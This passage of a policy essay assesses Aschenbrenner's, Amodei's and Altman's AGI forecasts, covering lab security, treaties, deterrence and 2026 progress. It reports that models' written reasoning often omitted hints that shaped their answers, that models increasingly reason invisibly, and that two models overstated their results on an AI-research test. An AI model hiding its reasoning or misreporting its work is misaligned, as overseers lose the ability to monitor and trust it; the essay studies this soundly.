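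Aschenbrenner thought theft was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, he estimated that American companies' secret methods could soon provide as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Thousands of employees had access to the most important secrets, and one of them could explain a key method in a one-hour call. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offers some chance against the most capable states. He predicted that the companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest.

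Outsiders can't easily tell whether that happened, since neither side would announce it. But China may not have needed to steal the most important method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason at length, without publishing the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and described how it was trained. Aschenbrenner hoped to keep this sort of breakthrough from China. Unless DeepSeek had inside help, a capable rival can rediscover such a method once it knows one exists, so locking down the laboratories would protect a smaller lead than he assumed.

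Tight security would also slow research. Aschenbrenner wants data centres with no connection to outside networks, and vetted researchers working in secure rooms under constant monitoring. He argues that the United States would do better at 90% of its present pace than at full pace with China copying its work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research too. If so, the security measures would use up part of the country's lead.

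Still, the weakness Aschenbrenner described was real, and the industry has started to work on it. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a task force of about 40 people who want American laboratories to have the option of the highest security level within three years. Aschenbrenner doubts that companies can reach that level alone. He cites one expert's estimate that, even after a private crash programme on security, China could probably still steal a model if it made the theft its top priority.

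### Treaties, and what a lead is for

Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that secretly broke an agreement might win outright, and each side would expect the other to try.

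Critics can use Aschenbrenner's own forecast to argue that a treaty could be enforced. If superintelligence takes a trillion-dollar cluster and 100 gigawatts of power, a government would struggle to hide the attempt from satellites. Aschenbrenner could answer that algorithms are improving too, by his estimate at half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given result falls to a hundredth in four years, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites. A treaty might therefore delay superintelligence by several years, longer than the lead he hopes for, but it would get harder to enforce.

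Once the United States has clearly won, Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for limits on dangerous uses. Critics reply that countries should find it easier to negotiate while nobody has superintelligence. They point to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union refused partly because the United States already had the bomb.

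The lead is meant to allow time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner calls the problem unsolved but solvable. Companies mostly train models by having people rate their answers, which stops working once the raters can't follow what the model has done. If a model wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no rater would know whether the code contained a security hole.

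Aschenbrenner expects researchers to muddle through on alignment. People can often check work they couldn't produce themselves, and one model can help them find another's mistakes. Once researchers trust systems somewhat smarter than themselves, they could use them to help align the next ones. He worries about the speed of an intelligence explosion, which might turn roughly human-level systems into vastly superhuman ones in less than a year. He thinks the United States would race ahead regardless if its lead were only two months, but that a two-year lead would let it stop for six months or move much of its computing power to safety research.

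The United States might not slow down even if it had a lead. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed. Aschenbrenner needs leaders who fear China enough to race and then trust their lead enough to slow down, and he gives little reason to expect both from the same people.

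### The Project

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028. He compares this with the response to COVID-19 in March 2020, when, within weeks, Congress went from near-indifference to spending more than 10% of national income. A frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, could prompt a similarly sudden response. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions for chips and power.

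The government control Aschenbrenner proposes would not require literal nationalisation. The laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and companies could later sell civilian products. His strongest reason for government control has little to do with China. He argues that if superintelligence is a weapon comparable to nuclear arms, an elected government should command it, because no comparable system of courts, laws and checks constrains a startup's chief executive.

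Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". Critics replied that the description helps to bring about what it describes, because if American officials adopt his view, they will start racing and give China a reason to race back. They drew on the theory of securitisation, which studies how leaders present an issue as a threat to a nation's survival to justify measures that ordinary politics would never allow. The number of deaths doesn't determine which issues get this treatment. If pollution from a foreign power station killed ten people a year, hardly anyone would expect the victims' government to bomb it, but the same government might well order an air raid over a missile that killed five. By one critic's count, Aschenbrenner mentions national security 31 times and humanity 6 times.

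Some historical evidence supports this. In a 2023 thesis, Nathan Sears examined ten cases of dangers to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and global warming. He found that great powers tended to fail when each put its own survival ahead of the common danger, though they did better on a few problems, such as the ozone hole. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues more broadly that talk of imminent AGI makes the AI industry's present course look inevitable and essential to American dominance.

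The critics are right that Aschenbrenner advocates a policy as well as predicting events. He calls The Project the only sane option and wants it to start early, and in *V. Parting Thoughts* he lists "America must lead" among the tenets of "AGI realism". But a forecast can influence events and still be correct. He can fairly answer that officials would notice a decisive weapon without his help. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, almost two years before his essay, so rivalry with China was already shaping policy.

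### Amodei's entente

Amodei wants democracies to pursue an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of them would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat and a share in the benefits of powerful AI as an incentive. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War.

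Both Amodei and Aschenbrenner compare their offers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner promises not to interfere in other countries' affairs, but Amodei wants them, in return, to support a strategy of promoting democracy. He also hopes that AI will help dissidents get around censors. An authoritarian government could accept Aschenbrenner's offer and survive, but would have much more to fear from Amodei's.

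In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman writes more about scarcity than about rivals. He warns that unless people produce enough chips and energy, AI will be a limited resource that countries fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich. But two months earlier, in a July 2024 Washington Post article, he had taken a position closer to that of the other two essays. He presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states, with no third option, and asked for stronger security, more infrastructure and clearer export rules.

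Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argues against the entente in *The Hopium Wars*. He calls the race to build AGI a "suicide race", in which everybody loses if anyone finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He also argues that an American push would almost guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would neglect safety to win.

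Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular purposes, such as medicine or driving. Each country would set safety standards for them, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and would forbid AGI until a developer could show with numbers that the risk was tiny. By his figures, American regulators already expect a nuclear reactor's yearly risk of meltdown to be below one in a million. He thinks the United States and China would adopt these rules out of self-interest and could then press other countries to follow.

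Racing makes sense only if it reduces the risk of a permanent dictatorship by more than it raises the risk of losing control of AI. Tegmark gives good reasons to worry about control, but his plan works only if Beijing worries too and if regulators can tell a very capable tool from AGI. Amodei doesn't answer him directly in the sequel, but says he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons.

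He does answer another worry, that democracies might misuse the power the entente gives them. He now wants them to use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and fears that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He also lists AI companies among the possible threats.

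### Would a rival let the leader win?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept much of Aschenbrenner's premise but reject his conclusion. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They agree that superintelligence might give one country a monopoly on power, and argue that China would therefore never wait for the United States to finish building it.

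"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying, then quietly corrupt the training data or bribe an insider. If that failed, it could attack the cooling or power supply with computer viruses and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Burying the site would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the best researchers at an American project would also be Chinese nationals, which would make it harder to maintain the secrecy the project depends on.

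Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this. He writes that the incentives for a first strike will be tremendous, and wants the government to defend data centres against sabotage and attack. He proposes offering China a deal once it knows it can't win. But a country that expects to lose permanently has the most reason to attack just before that point, so the offer might come too late.

MAIM would require each side to know how close the other was to superintelligence, and a mistaken guess could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing because deterrence slows both sides down, but points out that better defences against spies and hackers could make deterrence more dangerous by leaving missiles as the only remaining threat. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that China might sabotage a data centre through its many foreign components before it opened,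 and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

### What governments did

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission advises Congress and can't start such a programme itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites both the essay and the commission's report, which shows that the essay was getting attention in these debates, but not that it caused the recommendation.

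President Biden had required companies that trained the largest models to share their safety results with the government, but President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI to speed up science. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but his order didn't merge the AI companies or put the government in charge of building AGI.

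Trump loosened a restriction on chip exports that both essays supported. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The next month Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He believes China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. A government that shared his and Aschenbrenner's view of AI would hardly have allowed these sales, so Washington had not fully adopted either Aschenbrenner's argument or the securitisation his critics feared.

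The US government may already have a legal way to take control of AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct where essential supplies go. If the president directed enough computing power to a national project, private companies could no longer train leading models, though lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

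In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The department wanted control over how it could use a finished model, which is much less than taking over the research. OpenAI and Anthropic are still private competitors in December 2026, but Aschenbrenner expected the government's project to start between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast could still come true.

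## How have the forecasts held up, and did they change the timelines debate?

Aschenbrenner's forecasts are the easiest of the three to check, because he gave yearly figures for computing power, investment and electricity. Nathan Delisle compared them with public data in June 2025, a year after the essay came out. He started from GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and drew a line rising by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. He then checked how far newer models fell from it, mostly using Epoch AI's estimates. For algorithms and unhobbling, he combined the gains that researchers had published.

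| Measure | Forecast for mid-2025 | What Delisle found |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 0.5 OOM a year | xAI's Grok 3 about 0.4 OOM above the line; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 about 0.24 below |
| Algorithms | 0.5 OOM a year | 0.4–0.8 OOM a year |
| Unhobbling | 0.5 OOM a year, on Delisle's reading | 0.2–0.9 OOM a year |
| Largest training cluster | About 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent | 100,000–150,000 |
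| AI investment | About $300 billion a year | About $320 billion at four companies, not all for AI |
| Share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3–2.9% |

Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported Aschenbrenner's pace, but Delisle's figure for algorithms is probably too high. He estimated a 1.5-fold gain from better training procedures, a twofold gain from designs that use only part of the network at a time, and a 1.2-fold gain from better data. Together these make about 3.5-fold, or tenfold with the most optimistic published numbers. He spread the gains over 15 months to get a yearly rate, but 27 months had passed since OpenAI released GPT-4, which lowers the rate to about 0.25 to 0.45 OOM a year. The companies' secret methods could make the true rate higher, but one reader warned that few of the training procedures that promise big savings are ever used in large training runs.

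The unhobbling figure is close to a guess, because there is no agreed way to convert such improvements into orders of magnitude. Delisle's best example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% after trial-and-error training, with no change to the underlying model. The electricity figure also makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because it includes power that companies had contracted for but were not yet using.

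### Two years on

Two reviews on the Effective Altruism Forum covered more of the essay, and both relied heavily on AI. In March 2026, Jamie Harris had Claude check the main claims and Google's Gemini criticise the results. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) followed in June. Its author says that more than 30% of the text is probably AI-generated and that Claude helped gather the evidence for each verdict.

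The scorecard rates three predictions as on track: models outperforming college graduates, the growth of effective compute, and the surge in investment. It marks the prediction that open-source models would fade as wrong and leaves four others undecided. The verdict on effective compute rests on Delisle's audit, so it has the same problem with the 15 months. The scorecard also places superintelligence in the 2030s, but Aschenbrenner expected it by the end of this decade. Readers disputed the verdict on open-source models because the best models are still proprietary, but open-source models trail them by only months, so they have not faded.

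Aschenbrenner's forecasts about capabilities have held up well. When he wrote, the best score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was about 60%, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, close to the highest score the test allows. The progress extends beyond multiple-choice questions. Chandra et al. (October 2026), in "TheoPhysEval", gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day, and it got 49 right.

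Aschenbrenner also predicted that models would improve by thinking for much longer before they answer. OpenAI released o1 three months after the essay. Dubach credits him with foreseeing a kind of model that did not yet exist. Aschenbrenner deserves some credit, but he had worked at OpenAI until two months before he published, and the company must already have been developing o1 by then.

Longer thinking has let models complete longer tasks. GPT-4 could stay on track for a few minutes, and Aschenbrenner wanted models that could work for the equivalent of months. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Going from five minutes to a working day is roughly a hundredfold increase, and going from a day to several months is roughly another hundredfold, so models have covered about half the distance in orders of magnitude.

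Cluster size is harder to score. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100-equivalents and draw about 1 gigawatt. Companies have planned sites on that scale, and according to Dubach, Meta's Hyperion is to reach 7.5 gigawatts. But that figure is planned capacity, and a large site may be used mostly to answer users rather than to train models. The forecast was about chips that train one model together, and companies rarely disclose that number.

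Aschenbrenner's view that power would be the main constraint in the United States has more support. Dubach reports waits of up to six years for large gas turbines and says Meta ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion data center.

Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment has held up less well. He thought models' written reasoning would be valuable for monitoring them. Dubach cites tests in which researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Dubach calls the strong form of the optimism refuted. That seems right for the claim that models usually learn the behaviour people intended, but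 nobody has yet tried Aschenbrenner's wider plan, using trusted models to align smarter ones, on a superhuman system.

### The $100 billion forecast

In the review, Harris called revenue the clearest miss, comparing a forecast of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 with a best figure of $60 billion. In the essay, Aschenbrenner asks when a single big technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, will earn $100 billion a year from AI. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", counted $100 billion by July, but that was for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so it doesn't show whether a single big technology company had reached that level.

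No single company was close to $100 billion in AI revenue by the middle of the year. The figures here are run rates, which project a recent month or quarter over a full year. Microsoft's AI business had a run rate above $37 billion in the quarter to March (Neowin, *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026), and Anthropic announced in May that it had passed $47 billion (Willison, 2026). Microsoft's Azure passed $100 billion (Gerut, *Microsoft’s cloud just hit a new milestone*, 2026), but that figure covers its whole cloud business, not only AI.

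The mid-2026 date was also slightly too early by Aschenbrenner's own arithmetic. He assumed revenue would be $10 billion in early 2025 and double every six months, which gives $80 billion in mid-2026 and $100 billion that autumn. If the doubling starts from the last figure he had, OpenAI's $2 billion in February 2024, revenue reaches $100 billion around December 2026.

Anthropic has nearly kept to that line. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October, when the line was at about $87 billion. The run rate had grown by 14% in a month, and two more months of that growth would take it past $100 billion. But the figure depends heavily on the latest 28 days of usage, and Anthropic warns investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports actual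 revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion.

The forecast missed its date, perhaps by only half a year, and the company closest to meeting it is not the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind. He expected AI to become the main source of revenue for America's largest corporations, which would then be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars each, but they invested first. According to Nolan, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing, though it made an operating loss in the third quarter.

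### Is AGI by 2027 still plausible?

Aschenbrenner's test for AGI was whether AI could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and his forecast runs to the end of 2027. Forecasters who follow the question closely have moved towards his forecast. "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (AI Futures Project, November 2026) reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

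The most direct test, Epoch AI's "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), points the other way. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

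Epoch AI's test and the AI Futures Project's forecast are compatible, because the test measured what models could do in 2026 and the forecast is for 2027. The forecast's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, but a tool that writes code and runs experiments quickly could do that while still needing people to have the ideas. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. On this evidence, AI is much closer to meeting the engineer's half of Aschenbrenner's definition than the researcher's half, and AGI by 2027 is plausible, though there is no clear sign of it yet.

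### Has powerful AI arrived?

Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Late-2026 models meet some parts of his definition and clearly miss others.

AI models can prove unsolved theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, Dan Kagan-Kans reports in "I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution" (November 2026). The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it says settles how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large matrices (grids of numbers) grows with their size, as Andreas Maier describes in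 "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (November 2026). In mathematics, the comparison with a Nobel Prize winner is no longer far-fetched. But Amodei asked for that level in most relevant fields, and mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof, whereas no such check exists for the extremely good novel he also asked for.

Models can use a computer much as a remote worker does. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Models can work alone for hours and sometimes days, but not yet reliably for weeks. Many copies can work together. CNN (October 2026), in "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy", describes about 950 Claude agents that searched DNA databases for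 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. But nobody yet knew what the system does, and a scientist who trained at the University of Copenhagen said a team there had already made essentially the same finding. Amodei imagined millions of copies and discoveries that change what biologists can do.

The protein results are closer to his predictions about medicine. "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (OpenAI, November 2026) showed that a general-purpose model could design new proteins, which usually takes specialised software. Proteins based on its designs showed signs of attaching to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to "OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets" (UA.News, November 2026). Attaching to a target is an early step towards a drug, and the slow steps that McCarty and Teslo described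 come after it.

None of this confirms or refutes the compressed 21st century, because Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives. Even someone who thinks it arrived in late 2026 can't judge his predictions before 2031. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further, which moves his earliest date slightly, to 2027.

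Altman's forecast is also hard to score, because only about 800 of his "few thousand days" have passed and he said it could take longer. His later essays are bolder. In "Reflections", published in January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence. In "The Gentle Singularity", published that June, he wrote that systems that produce novel insights would probably arrive in 2026 and that robots that do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. The mathematical proofs bear out the first prediction.

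### Did the essays change anyone's mind?

The essays changed some people's views on timelines. Harris wrote that *Situational Awareness* had influenced many people's thinking about timelines and risk, including Harris's own. But it is hard to tell how many readers changed their minds and how many found a good statement of what they already suspected. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the essay a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, which suggests that it did more to spread insiders' views to outsiders than to change what insiders thought.

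*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, shows how hard it is to trace the essays' influence. Like *Situational Awareness*, it describes automated AI researchers and a race with China. Its introduction quotes Altman on superintelligence, but the quotation comes from "Reflections", not *The Intelligence Age*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is also a former OpenAI researcher, like Aschenbrenner. In 2021 he published a scenario of AI progress up to 2026, and he already expected AGI within a few years when the first of the three essays appeared. The essays therefore can't be the source of his view, though they may have helped him find an audience.

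Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, described Aschenbrenner's influence in Silicon Valley and Washington as outsize. The size of his fund, which Fortune was calling multibillion-dollar by March 2026, is evidence that investors, at least, took him seriously. But they could have backed him because they expected demand for chips and electricity to rise, without believing in AGI by 2027. For the same reason, the fund's collapse in July 2026 is weak evidence about his timeline.

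New models probably did more than the essays to shorten timelines. In late 2024, just after the essays, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, from 2% to 24%. Anyone whose timeline shortened that winter could have been reacting to the essays or to o3. The AI Futures Project's dates are stronger evidence, because they moved in both directions, which an essay from 2024 can't explain. The group set its scenario in 2027, then came to expect AGI later, and in November 2026 returned to 2027 because of evidence about the speed of research.

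Many experts have hardly moved towards the essays' timelines. For "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records on past forecasting questions. Outperforming professionals in all those occupations is much harder than automating AI research, so the answers don't flatly contradict Aschenbrenner. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs.

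The dispute also isn't mainly about how quickly models will improve on tests, because someone could have predicted every test score correctly and still believe, as the panel's median expert does, that a model that passes the tests is decades away from doing everyone's job. Some score forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecaster in one survey expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters have done worse on AI progress more broadly. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were somewhat closer.
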